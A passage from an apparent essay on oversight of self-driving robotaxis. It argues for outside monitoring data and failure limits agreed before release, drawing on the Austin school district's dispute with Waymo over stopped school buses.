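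Monitoring is more reliable if some of the data comes from outside the company. In Austin, the cameras on the buses provided that data. But few cameras record how a robotaxi passes a toddler on the pavement, so a regulator would probably need the company's logs.

The company should also decide before release what result would count as a failure and what its cars will do if it occurs. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours until it was sure the problem was fixed. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief, who said the company declined and "did not agree with our risk assessment." Waymo pointed to its low overall rate of pedestrian injuries, which doesn't show how its cars behave beside a stopped school bus. A limit agreed in advance, such as suspending service near schools after two confirmed violations, would have made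 the dispute more specific.
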